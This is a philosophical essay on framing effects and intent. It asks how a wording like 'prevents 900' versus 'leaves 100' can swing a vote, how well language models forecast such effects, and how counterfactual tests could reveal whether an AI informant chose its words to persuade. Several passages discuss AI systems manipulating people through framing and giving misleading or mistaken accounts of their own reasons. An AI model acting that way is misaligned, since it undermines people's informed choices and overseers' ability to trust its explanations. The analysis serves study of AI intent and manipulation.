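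The accident rule involves no gamble, so this explanation doesn't directly apply. A 1988 experiment by Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth is a closer match. In it, people rated minced beef more highly when it was labelled 75% lean than when it was labelled 25% fat. One explanation is that a favourable label brings favourable things to mind. "Prevents 900" may work in the same way, by making people think about accidents that won't happen. If so, a campaigner who chooses it for its effect is taking advantage of a quirk in how people think.

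Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003) offer an explanation of framing effects that is more favorable to the audience. In *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, they asked people to describe a four-ounce cup with water up to the two-ounce line. People tended to call it "half full" if it had previously been empty and "half empty" if it had been full. Speakers' choice between survival and mortality figures for medical treatments likewise depended on what they were comparing the outcome with. In two further experiments, McKenzie and Nelson gave listeners only the description and asked about the past. Listeners who heard "half empty" tended to infer, correctly, that the cup used to be full.

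Shlomi Sher and McKenzie (2006) repeated this with real cups in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Participants started with a full cup and an empty one, and poured half the water from the full cup into the other. The experimenter then asked for either the "half-full" cup or the "half-empty" one. Both cups were now half full, so either fit the request, but people who heard "half empty" were more likely to pick the cup that had started full. Sher and McKenzie say that a framing *leaks information* if listeners can infer something relevant from a speaker's choice of it, beyond its literal content.

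Suppose, using invented percentages, that speakers say "prevents 900" 80% of the time when a rule does better than similar rules and 40% of the time when it does worse. Otherwise they say "leaves 100". A listener who initially thinks the rule is equally likely to be better or worse should put the chance that it is better at two in three after hearing "prevents 900", and at one in four after hearing "leaves 100". A perfectly rational listener could therefore support the rule after one phrase and oppose it after the other, even though both describe the same number of accidents.

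An audience can therefore draw different conclusions from two framings with the same literal content, and one framing may give a more accurate impression than the other. "Prevents 900" correctly suggests that a rule is unusually good if similar rules usually prevent 700 accidents in 1,000. That suggestion is false if similar rules usually prevent 990, and "leaves 100" is then the better description. So an informant may have a reason unrelated to the vote for preferring one wording.

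But the reliability of this inference depends on how the speaker usually chooses wording. When the campaigner or the clerk uses "prevents 900", the phrase gives no information about how this rule compares with others, but readers who don't know how the speaker chose it may still draw the usual conclusion. The novice's wording may be the most informative of the three, because a novice probably chooses as most speakers do, and listeners' inferences are adapted to speakers like that.

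It isn't clear how much of a given framing effect comes from leakage and how much from bias, and some of it may come from ambiguity. David Mandel (2014) pointed out that "200 people will be saved" can mean that *at least* 200 will be, which would make the two versions of the disease problem different in content. In his experiments the effect disappeared when the numbers came with the word "exactly". Christina Chick and colleagues (2016) removed the ambiguity and still found framing effects, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the full explanation. Either way, a careful informant could write "exactly 900" if the experts' estimate were that exact.

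The philosopher Neil Levy goes further and argues that nudges in general work by giving people reasons. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing the incentives much. As Parmer (2023) sets out the central claim in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, nudges make a consideration salient and dispose us to give it the weight it really has. For instance, a framing can work as an implicit recommendation, and it is often sensible to follow a recommendation from someone who knows more.

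Parmer is sympathetic but points out that a salient consideration may be a bad reason. A tobacco advertisement can make it salient that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can say that our reasoning misfires in such cases, but then he needs to explain what counts as misfiring. Parmer also thinks that people can reason well while someone is nudging them, and that this is a separate danger because a designer can use their good reasoning to lead them where the designer wants. The campaigner seems to be doing this. Readers who take "prevents 900" as a sign that the rule beats its rivals are using a rule of thumb that usually works, and the campaigner is counting on it. So even if framings work by giving reasons, that doesn't show that everyone who uses them is blameless.

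### Forecasting the average reaction

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested how well GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 105,165 participants and measured 476 effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from each experiment, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none, which was at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

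A model's predictions can correlate highly with the true effects even if it gets the size of every effect wrong. If it always predicted twice the true effect, the correlation would be 1. In a later version of the study, led by Ashokkumar and published in *Nature*, GPT-4 ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley.

This matters a lot for the accident rule. Suppose the informant's table came from a model that predicts framing effects twice their real size but gets the midpoint between "prevents 900" and "leaves 100" right. The real figures would then be about 58% and 51%, not 62% and 47%. "Prevents 900" would still be the more popular wording, but the rule would pass with either one, so the informant's choice would not have decided the vote, though the informant agonized over it in the belief that it would. A campaigner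 can choose a wording from the ranking alone, but anyone who wants to know whether the choice matters also needs the size of the effect.

Models exaggerate framing effects by varying amounts, which makes their forecasts harder to correct. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports simulations of the news frames on crime, terrorism, health care and stimulus, with 400 artificial respondents per version. When the respondents were defined only by demographics, the model Qwen reproduced the pattern of human effects well (a correlation of 0.85), but its average effect was 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 in humans. A more elaborate way of building the respondents reduced this to between 0.39 and 0.48, and to 0.31 with another model, Gemma. The effects were therefore exaggerated roughly threefold to sixfold, compared with twofold in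 the *Nature* study, so halving every prediction would still leave large errors for these frames.

Other tests gave similar results. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models the same survey experiment that people had taken, on how accurate information seems. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but not consistently at the same size as in people. Zhu and colleagues' simulations got the right direction for individuals on all three tasks, including a version of the disease problem, and in five of six comparisons between human and simulated groups. The disease problem is a weak test of foresight, though, because it is one of the most famous experiments in psychology, and a model trained on descriptions of it could recall the result instead of predicting it.

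Outside surveys, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. Their system was less accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, the sort of topics on which people most often accuse each other of slanted wording. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that methods for predicting behaviour from task descriptions could fail badly under conditions unlike those in the training data, sometimes getting the direction of a relationship backwards, and that standard checks didn't reveal this in advance. An informant could therefore have an excellent record on familiar questions and still be confidently wrong about a new one.

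Training a language model on past experiments improves its predictions of how people will respond. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies the model had not seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before training.

### Levels and individuals

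Predicting how much support a wording adds is a different task from predicting the level of support, and the informant must do both to know whether the rule will pass. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures accuracy about levels by asking how many real people one would have to poll to do as well as a simulation. It compares simulations with five weekly Economist/YouGov polls of American voters. The best simulator was as accurate as a poll of 28 people on 208 questions that appeared only once, and as accurate as a poll of 75 on 38 questions that pollsters had asked in more than one week.

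A poll of 28 people on an evenly divided question has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and a poll of 75 has a margin of about 11. With a poll of either size, an informant couldn't distinguish 53% support for the rule, the result when people hear both figures with the bad one first, from 47%, the result when they hear "leaves 100". The comparison between wordings may be more reliable, because an error about the rule's overall popularity could affect both forecasts equally and cancel out. But that doesn't help the informant tell which side of 50% each level of support falls on.

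Forecasts about particular people are much less accurate. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real Americans by giving a language model each person's answers to about 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

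The twins' answers were 75% accurate by another measure, which subtracts the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale, from 100%. Answers picked at random scored 63%. The detailed personal information improved the correlation but did not significantly improve accuracy over a model given only 14 demographic facts. It didn't improve estimates of the population's average answer either. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones, and their answers were less varied than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

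A system that predicts individuals well may still predict the public badly. According to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), changes that bring simulated answers closer to those of particular people can make the overall distribution less realistic. A system may also predict an overall effect without predicting how it varies between groups. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where an effect depends on some other factor, as when a framing works better on one group than on another.

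How much this matters depends on the informant. An office that publishes one report for everybody needs to predict only the average reaction. An AI system that words its answer separately for each user would have to predict each user's reaction, and current evidence suggests it would do so poorly. It might correctly predict that "prevents 900" wins more support overall but have little ability to predict whether the phrase will affect the person asking.

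### Can a forecast survive publication?

All these forecasts are private. Suppose the informant publishes one, telling people that 62% of them will support the rule. Some may join the winning side, while others may feel sorry for the losing side or decide that their support isn't needed. Publishing the forecast then makes it wrong. Correcting it may not seem to help, since people would react to the correction too.

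Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) showed that the informant needn't keep revising a forecast forever to allow for its effect on readers. Let *f*(*p*) be the percentage support that the rule actually gets if the informant publishes a forecast of *p* per cent. The forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in support. Actual support can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so there must be at least one forecast in that range that equals the support it produces.

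Suppose support for the accident rule is 62% when the published forecast is 50%, and rises by a fifth of a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. If the informant publishes 62%, support will be 64.4%, but if it publishes 65%, support will be exactly 65%. If people favour the underdog instead, and support falls by a fifth of a point for every point above 50%, the forecast that comes true is 60%.

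The condition about sudden jumps is important. Suppose many supporters lose interest when they hear that the rule will pass, so that support is 48% if the forecast is above 50% and 53% otherwise. Then no published figure can be right, because a forecast that the rule will pass makes it fail, and vice versa.

There can also be more than one correct forecast. If people follow the crowd strongly enough, a forecast of 35% might produce 35% support and a forecast of 65% might produce 65%. The informant could accurately publish either figure, but the rule would fail with the first and pass with the second. This is a clearer case of the original problem, because the informant can't choose between the figures by asking which is more accurate. Simon's result guarantees only that an accurate forecast exists if support doesn't jump as the forecast changes. It doesn't determine which forecast to publish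 if there are several, and finding even one requires knowing how people react to forecasts.

### How close is the informant?

No current language model could fill in the informant's table to the percentage point. Models can often predict which of two wordings will do better, at least on familiar kinds of question. They are less reliable at predicting how much better it will do, and worse still at predicting whom it will affect. Many of the tests used GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and newer models may be more accurate. But *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* included models with a reported training cutoff of June 2026, and the best simulator was still worth only a few dozen respondents.

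Knowing which wording is more persuasive, even without knowing by how much, may be enough to create the moral problem. An informant who knows only that "prevents 900" is the more persuasive phrase can't claim a novice's ignorance, although it can honestly say that it didn't know whether the wording would decide the vote. This knowledge is also enough for someone with bad aims. Bickley notes that Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most effective one from existing posts.

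An informant can also improve their foresight without a language model, by testing wordings on real people. If an office showed "prevents 900" to 2,000 randomly chosen members of the public and "leaves 100" to another 2,000, it would learn the difference in support to within about three points. That is easily precise enough to detect a gap of 15 points, but not to establish whether putting the good figure first raises support by three. Campaigns with money can already test their most important messages this way. Testing every sentence an office publishes would be impractical, so cheap simulations would make the biggest difference there, if they become accurate.

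## How could one tell whether the predicted effect was the reason for the framing?

The campaigner and the clerk both wrote "prevents 900", so nobody can tell them apart by reading their reports. Bratman's marks of intention distinguish them by what they would have done if things had gone differently. The *counterfactual test* simplifies this to whether the speaker would have chosen the same framing if the predicted effects had been different. A simple way to run it is to swap the effects. An examiner gives the informant a table in which "leaves 100" produces 62% support and "prevents 900" produces 47%, changes nothing else, and sees which framing it chooses.

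### Swapping the forecasts

Suppose the informant has only these two wordings to choose from, scores each, and writes the one with the higher score. "Prevents 900" gets 5 points for clarity and "leaves 100" gets 4. A wording that gets the rule passed earns another *w* points, where *w* is the weight the informant gives to the vote. With the real forecast, only "prevents 900" gets the rule passed, and after the swap only "leaves 100" does. In each pair of scores below, the score for "prevents 900" comes first.

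| Clarity | *w* | Scores with the real forecast | Scores after the swap | Does the informant switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 | No |
| 5 and 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 and 4 | 5 and 4.5 | No |
| 5 and 4 | 2 | 7 and 4 | 5 and 6 | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 and 5 | 5 and 5.5 | Yes |

An informant with *w* = 0 is like the clerk and keeps its wording. With *w* = 2 it switches, so the effect on the vote was one of its reasons. (It wasn't the only one. If no wording could have affected the vote, the informant would still have written "prevents 900" because it is clearer.)

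The test misses a motive that was present but did not change the choice. With *w* = 0.5, the informant wants the rule to pass, but not enough to give up a point of clarity, so it keeps "prevents 900", just as the clerk does. In general, the informant switches only if *w* is larger than the gap in clarity. The missed motive may not matter to the public, who got the sentence that a clerk would have given them, but it matters more to anyone who has to rely on the informant next time, when the gap may be smaller. An examiner can look for the motive by narrowing the gap. If someone redrafts "leaves 100" so that it scores 4.6 for clarity, it will score 5.1 after the swap and the informant will choose it.

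If the two wordings are equally clear, any *w* above zero, even 0.01, determines which one is used. The worry about framing is most serious here, because a preference too weak to affect any other decision can determine the wording and, through it, the result of the vote. Such ties may be common, since two accurate framings of one number are often about equally short and easy to read.

An informant with *w* = 0 has no reason to prefer either sentence in such a tie and might toss a coin. It could then write a different sentence after the swap by chance, so the examiner would have to repeat the test. Over many trials, a coin-tosser will write "prevents 900" about half the time with either table, while an informant that cares about the vote will choose its sentence according to the forecast.

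### Guaranteeing the result

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to machines, and several of their definitions use a different counterfactual. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that someone who intends an outcome wouldn't have acted if acting had made no difference to it. They assume an agent that has beliefs about what causes what, assigns every possible outcome a utility (a number for how much the agent wants that outcome), and picks the act with the highest expected utility. To find out what the agent intended, they suppose that an alternative act would also produce the outcomes of the original one. If the alternative would then be at least as good, those outcomes were what the agent wanted from the original act.

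More exactly, let EU stand for expected utility, *a* for the act the agent chose, and *b* for an alternative. The agent intends to affect an outcome by doing *a* if the outcome belongs to a set *S* such that

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with everything in *S* fixed as *a* would have left it)

and no smaller part of *S* is enough to make this true. The second condition keeps out side effects that the agent would have done without.

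The swap missed the motive of the informant with *w* = 0.5. For this informant, "prevents 900" scores 5.5. "Leaves 100" would score 4.5 if the rule were sure to pass anyway, and 5 if it were just as clear but the rule still failed. It reaches 5.5 only if it is just as clear and the rule passes. The smallest set that makes the two sentences equal therefore contains both clarity and the rule's passing, so the informant intends both. The same is true if *w* is 0.01. If *w* is zero, clarity alone makes the sentences equal, so the informant doesn't intend the rule to pass.

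Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider sets of outcomes because people can have more than one sufficient motive. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. He wants both dead and would have planted it to kill either one. If we consider each death separately, he seems to have intended neither, because he would have planted the bomb even if that death were not going to result.

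On this definition, then, foresight plus any stake in the vote amounts to intending the result. This seems harsh, but it depends on the fact that "prevents 900" is no more trouble to write than "leaves 100", so even a small stake is enough reason to choose one over the other. By contrast, Rozeboom's woman who asks for a day off presumably goes to some trouble to ask. If distracting her supervisor isn't worth that trouble by itself, she would stop asking once she was sure of seeing the parade. The definition then agrees with Rozeboom that she doesn't intend the distraction.

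The verdict also depends on how one describes the case. The calculation above treats clarity as an outcome, namely that readers understand the sentence easily. Someone could instead treat it as a fixed feature of the sentence, which can't be transferred to "leaves 100". Then even an informant with *w* = 200 wouldn't intend the rule to pass, because "leaves 100" with a guaranteed pass would score 204 and "prevents 900" would score 205. That is absurd, since this informant would switch sentences if the forecasts were swapped. Treating clarity as an outcome seems right here, but the definition doesn't require it.

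Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. They discuss a trolley case in which the trolley stops because it hits a man on a side track. The person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends his death if a single variable covers both. So the problem of closeness remains, as a problem about how many variables to use.

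The answer also depends on which alternative the act is compared with. Compared with silence, an informant with a stake in the vote writes "prevents 900" both to inform the public and to get the rule passed. Compared with writing "leaves 100", informing the public no longer counts as a reason, because either sentence would do that. Compared with giving both figures, the good one first, getting the rule passed no longer counts as a reason, because the forecast for that wording is 56% and the rule passes either way. A campaigner could exploit this by insisting on the last comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an act with the default or socially expected one. That is sensible, but people who disagree about how an office should report a rule will also disagree about what the office intended.

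Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the idea of guaranteeing the result but apply it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances, partly because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended outcome to be the best one possible. For example, an algorithm that recommends videos might want a user to keep watching. The user is most certain to do so after falling asleep with the app on, which the algorithm can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep, while Ward and colleagues' definition implies that it intentionally causes watching only when its choice of video determines whether the user keeps watching.

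This matters for an informant whose forecasts are uncertain. Suppose its forecasts could be wrong by up to four points, by the same amount for both wordings. If they are more than three points too low, "leaves 100" will also get over 50%. An informant that writes "prevents 900" then doesn't intentionally cause the rule to pass, however much it wants the rule to pass. In all other cases it does, provided it has some stake in the vote. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome affects something the agent values. The clerk values nothing that depends on the vote, so it can't intentionally cause the result even with a perfect forecast.

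### Definitions that need less

At least one definition of intent counts the clerk as intending the rule to pass. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton's fourth condition is that the agent has an aim. An agent meets this condition if it wants the result, or if it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. The clerk meets it in the second way, because "leaves 100" was available and the forecast was that the rule would fail with that wording. The definition therefore builds in the argument from foresight, and under it the clerk directly intends the rule to pass without having any stake in it. Carroll and colleagues summarize Ashton's definition differently, saying that an agent must benefit from a result to intend it.

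Ashton says that courts already infer intent from choices, since they can't look inside anybody's head. If someone knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, a court will infer the intent from that choice. But the gunman could have held fire, whereas the informant has to write something. By this test, if it had written "leaves 100", it would have intended the rule to fail, because "prevents 900" was less likely to cause that. Unless every wording leads to the same result, the informant counts as intending the result of the vote whatever it writes, so nobody can use the test to tell the campaigner from the clerk.

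Ashton later replaced the clause with a counterfactual one, on which an agent aims at a result if it would have acted differently had its act been unable to produce that result. This clears the clerk, but it also clears too many other agents. If neither "prevents 900" nor "leaves 100" could get the rule passed, the informant with *w* = 2 would still choose the clearer sentence, so the test clears it too. Its interest in the vote shows in its choice only when the other wording would win the votes, as it does after a swap.

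The original clause may work better in law than in philosophy. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind. Courts infer it, impute it and sometimes more or less invent it to allocate blame and manage risk. If that is right, a court could reasonably say that an AI system intended to swing a vote even if the court had not found out why the system chose its words.

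*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) uses Bentham's term "oblique" to distinguish side effects from the results an agent aims at. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it is nearly certain given the act, or nearly certain given the result the agent aims at, regardless of what the agent values. Suppose someone plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, and the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. Similarly, given a good forecast, the clerk obliquely intends the rule to pass. But Ashton notes that the bomber also obliquely intends not to go shopping that day, so oblique intent alone is weak grounds for blame.

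Carroll and colleagues instead say that a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They want to exclude flukes, such as a system that tries actions at random and happens to do something manipulative. The informant with *w* = 0.5 isn't a fluke, because it worked out how each wording would serve its objective and added half a point, although the half point changed nothing. A clerk who reads the forecast but gives it no weight hasn't planned anything about the vote. Carroll and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on when we can understand a system as planning.

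The following verdicts on whether the informant intended the rule to pass are for clarity scores of 5 and 4, with clarity treated as an outcome.

| Test or definition | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It switches when the effects are swapped | No | No | Yes |
| It would lose its reason if the alternative guaranteed the same results | No | Yes | Yes |
| It foresaw the result and benefits from it | No | Yes | Yes |
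| It planned how the wording would serve an objective | No | Yes | Yes |
| It foresaw the result and had an alternative less likely to cause it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle three count foresight plus any stake as intent, and the last doesn't require a stake. It is probably best to treat the first two rows as answers to different questions. The swap tests whether the informant cared enough about the vote to change its wording, and the guarantee tests whether it cared at all. An informant with *w* = 0.01 and a much clearer sentence available did care about the vote, but calling its report an attempt to swing the vote would be misleading.

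### Running the test on a machine

With a human clerk, the swap is mostly a thought experiment, because the clerk has already seen the real table. An AI system is easier to test, since an examiner can restart it with a different table as often as necessary.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by guaranteeing the result its answer might be aimed at and checking whether the answer changed. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it responded to a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a great choice when the user had already mentioned one, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. In another case, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended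 the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. The agent seemed to be after the coin, but when researchers put the coin right in front of it, it ignored the coin and carried on to the right. An informant could be misleading in the same way. If phrases like "prevents 900" have always won more support than the alternatives, a system that writes them out of habit will behave exactly like one that writes them to win votes. Telling the two apart requires a table in which those phrases win less support than the alternatives.

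It is hard to change only one thing at a time, though. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either explanation is more plausible than the naive one, that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives and refused because the user already knew how.

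Swapping the forecasts could mislead an examiner for a similar reason. An informant that cares only about being understood might see that "leaves 100" now wins more support and conclude that people find it clearer than expected. It might also worry about information leakage and take the new forecast as a sign that readers infer something different from the phrase. Either way, it could switch phrasings without caring about the vote. To prevent this, the examiner should tell the informant how well readers understood each version and keep those figures the same after the swap.

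Language models pose a further difficulty because they choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Running a model many times with each table shows how often it switches, but not whether it would have switched on the occasion in question. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a method for this. An examiner first classifies the actual answer by a meaningful feature, such as whether it emphasizes the accidents prevented or the accidents remaining. The method then infers which random factors could have produced an answer with that feature, holds them fixed, and works out how the model would have answered in the changed situation. Classifying answers by emphasis keeps a trivial change, such as "averts" for "prevents", from counting as a switch.

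*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes measuring an agent's "intention quotient" for a given result, which is roughly how close the agent came to making that result as likely as it could, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high quotient is evidence that the agent acted intentionally, and a low one is evidence that it didn't. The evidence is insufficient if the quotient is in between or the agent had little influence over the result. To get more evidence, the method generates counterfactual scenarios and averages the quotient over them. The clerk and the campaigner both score 1 with the real forecast, since they chose the wording that passes the rule. If half the scenarios use the swapped table, the campaigner still averages 1, but the clerk averages 0.5. The clerk's score is then no longer evidence of intent, but it isn't evidence against intent either, because only an agent that tends to act against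 the result gets a low score.

All these methods test the speaker at the moment of writing, but the framing may have been chosen earlier. Suppose the clerk's office adopted its house style years ago because it helps rules to pass. The clerk will keep the usual wording when the forecasts are swapped, even though someone originally chose it for its effect. A Singapore court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After another company's software failed, a trading algorithm sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate, a price the algorithm's programmer had set nine months earlier. Because the algorithm always did the same thing in the same conditions, the court looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing it. A language model's habits come largely from training. If training rewarded a model for winning people over, it might favour persuasive wording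 without using any forecast, and swapping the forecasts would not reveal that the wording came from this reward.

### Asking the speaker

An examiner could also just ask for the reason. In a 2018 exchange on the forum LessWrong, several AI safety researchers disagreed about how much this would achieve. The exchange began with Stuart Armstrong's post *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it is helpful and keeps the user in control. Armstrong imagines a valet whose ageing employer wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The employer won't have time for all the albums, so the valet could change the will just by putting flattering or unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be much better to choose a representative selection, or to ask the employer what he cares about and choose photos relevant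 to that.

But suppose the employer wants to give the money to charity and has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. Emphasizing low administrative costs, animals, or people close to home would each fit his present values and lead him to a different choice. Armstrong thinks we could list clearly manipulative methods, such as threats and tricks, and train an AI to avoid them, but this would be pointless if the AI could convince anyone of anything in "a gentle and enjoyable one hour conversation". He concludes that we have to judge the AI by the outcome, comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with some idealized version of what they should believe and value.

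The informant in the accident rule case can decide the vote with two true words and needs no such extraordinary powers. No list of forbidden methods would include those words. Armstrong is right that we can't identify the campaigner by the method used. But judging by outcomes requires knowing how the public would vote under ideal conditions, which nobody does. It also can't distinguish the campaigner from the clerk, because both produce the same outcome.

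Paul Christiano replied that a third option is to look at what the AI is trying to do. If he asked his AI "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" and it said it was trying to get him to believe something, he could tell it to stop. If it gave a misleading answer, he could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. To survive enough of this, the AI would have to construct an elaborate set of lies. He thought this made a good definition because there is no blurry ground between an AI that is behaving well and one that is lying on that scale. Rohin Shah also thought that motives were what mattered. If an AI steered the billionaire towards administrative costs because it had noticed that he is frugal, Shah would not object, but he would if it did so to make the charities easier for it to evaluate.

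Wei Dai described a case that Christiano's questions would not detect. An AI offers to go through the main arguments for and against some moral view. It is completely honest, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument. It also arranges the arguments to be easy to understand, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as they like, get honest answers, and still end up believing something false.

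This AI would pass the counterfactual test too. It would have used the clearest arrangement even if that had been the least convincing, so its *w* is zero. Dai's case is therefore not a counterexample to the test as a test of reasons, but it shows how much can go wrong without a bad reason. It also raises a doubt about the clarity scores. If an informant finds "prevents 900" clearer partly because such phrases persuade people, then persuasiveness affects its choice through the 5 points for clarity, and swapping the forecasts won't reveal this.

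Christiano accepted that such an AI could lead people to wrong conclusions, but pointed out that people also reach wrong conclusions on their own. He wanted an AI that tries to influence people's values only in the way they want, and he didn't expect it to eliminate moral error. Dai answered that people often have little idea how they want to be influenced, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine how it influenced them. This seems true of most readers of an official notice, who have never considered whether they would rather hear about the accidents prevented or the accidents that still happen.

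Armstrong thought that Christiano's version of corrigibility was better than others he had seen, but that it relied too heavily on the AI's answers being informative. If asked about its aims, the manipulative valet could say without lying that it was trying to help its employer write his will as well as he could. An informant with *w* = 2 can also truthfully say that it chose "prevents 900" because that wording is clearer. Clarity was a sufficient reason, and the answer misleads only by leaving out the vote. The examiner therefore has to ask about the vote directly: "Would you have written this if 'leaves 100' had been more popular?" An informant that would have switched can't say yes without lying or being wrong about itself.

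Christiano's two possibilities leave out the second of these. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted a word the model hadn't chosen into its answer, then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. But if the researchers also inserted the concept of that word into the model's earlier internal activity, it tended to say it had meant it, sometimes with a made-up explanation. So its reply depended partly on that earlier activity, not just on rereading its answer and guessing. Its claim to have meant the word was still false, though it needn't have been lying. An informant may be just as wrong when it explains why it chose a phrase. If it says it wrote "prevents 900" only for clarity, the examiner can swap the forecasts, hold the clarity figures fixed, and see whether it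 still writes the same thing.

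## If every framing has a predictable effect, is choosing one for its effect still objectionable?

Suppose an examiner swaps the forecasts, the informant switches to "leaves 100", and everyone agrees that it chose the wording for its effect on the vote. The informant can still argue that every option on its list, including silence, would have decided whether the rule passed, so there was nothing wrong with choosing the influence it thought best. This is a version of the *inevitability argument*, which holds that because every presentation influences people somehow, choosing one for its influence is not in itself objectionable.

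### Carolyn's cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein (2008), in *Nudge*, made the argument famous with a fictional story about school lunches. Carolyn, who runs a large city's school cafeterias, tries different displays, with desserts first in some schools and last in others. She finds that rearranging the food can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as 25%. Her friends suggest five ways to arrange it: to make the students best off, at random, to get them to pick what they would have picked on their own, to favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or to maximize profits.

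Thaler and Sunstein prefer that Carolyn make the students best off. Because the students' choices depend on the display, it is unclear what they would pick on their own, though aiming for that sounds more respectful. Thaler and Sunstein call Carolyn a *choice architect*, someone responsible for organizing the setting in which other people choose. A doctor who has to describe the available treatments to a patient is one too. They call the objection to governments influencing choices "a literal nonstarter" because a government has to provide some starting point.

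Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, defends the argument and applies it to speech. She retells a story by the legal scholar William Simon, who early in his career defended a housekeeper, Mrs. Jones, accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Simon refused to tell her whether to accept a plea deal. He went through the pros and cons, in that order, and ended by saying that a deal wouldn't be "total justice". Mrs. Jones was ready to turn it down, but she accepted it after a more experienced colleague went through the same considerations in a different order, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, and left out the remark about justice.

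The colleague changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the order mattered. But Simon was trying to leave the decision to his client and seems to have influenced it anyway. Lichtenberg concludes that in practice we can almost never separate informing people from nudging them.

### What the critics concede

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch agree that however Carolyn displayed the dishes, their position would affect some students' choices. But in a passage that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they say that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". Till Grüne-Yanoff argues similarly in *Old wine in new casks* (2012) that a government isn't being paternalistic if it decides that it has no business improving people's welfare through design, even though its designs still affect people. He thinks nudges are manipulative partly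 because the government intends them to affect choices. So these critics accept that influence is inevitable but deny that anyone has to design for it.

The critics can therefore distinguish the clerk from the campaigner. The clerk's "prevents 900" wins as many votes as the campaigner's, but using it doesn't impose the clerk's will on anyone. The critics also don't have to recommend silence. Silence defeats the rule, so an opponent who says nothing for that reason is also deliberately influencing the vote.

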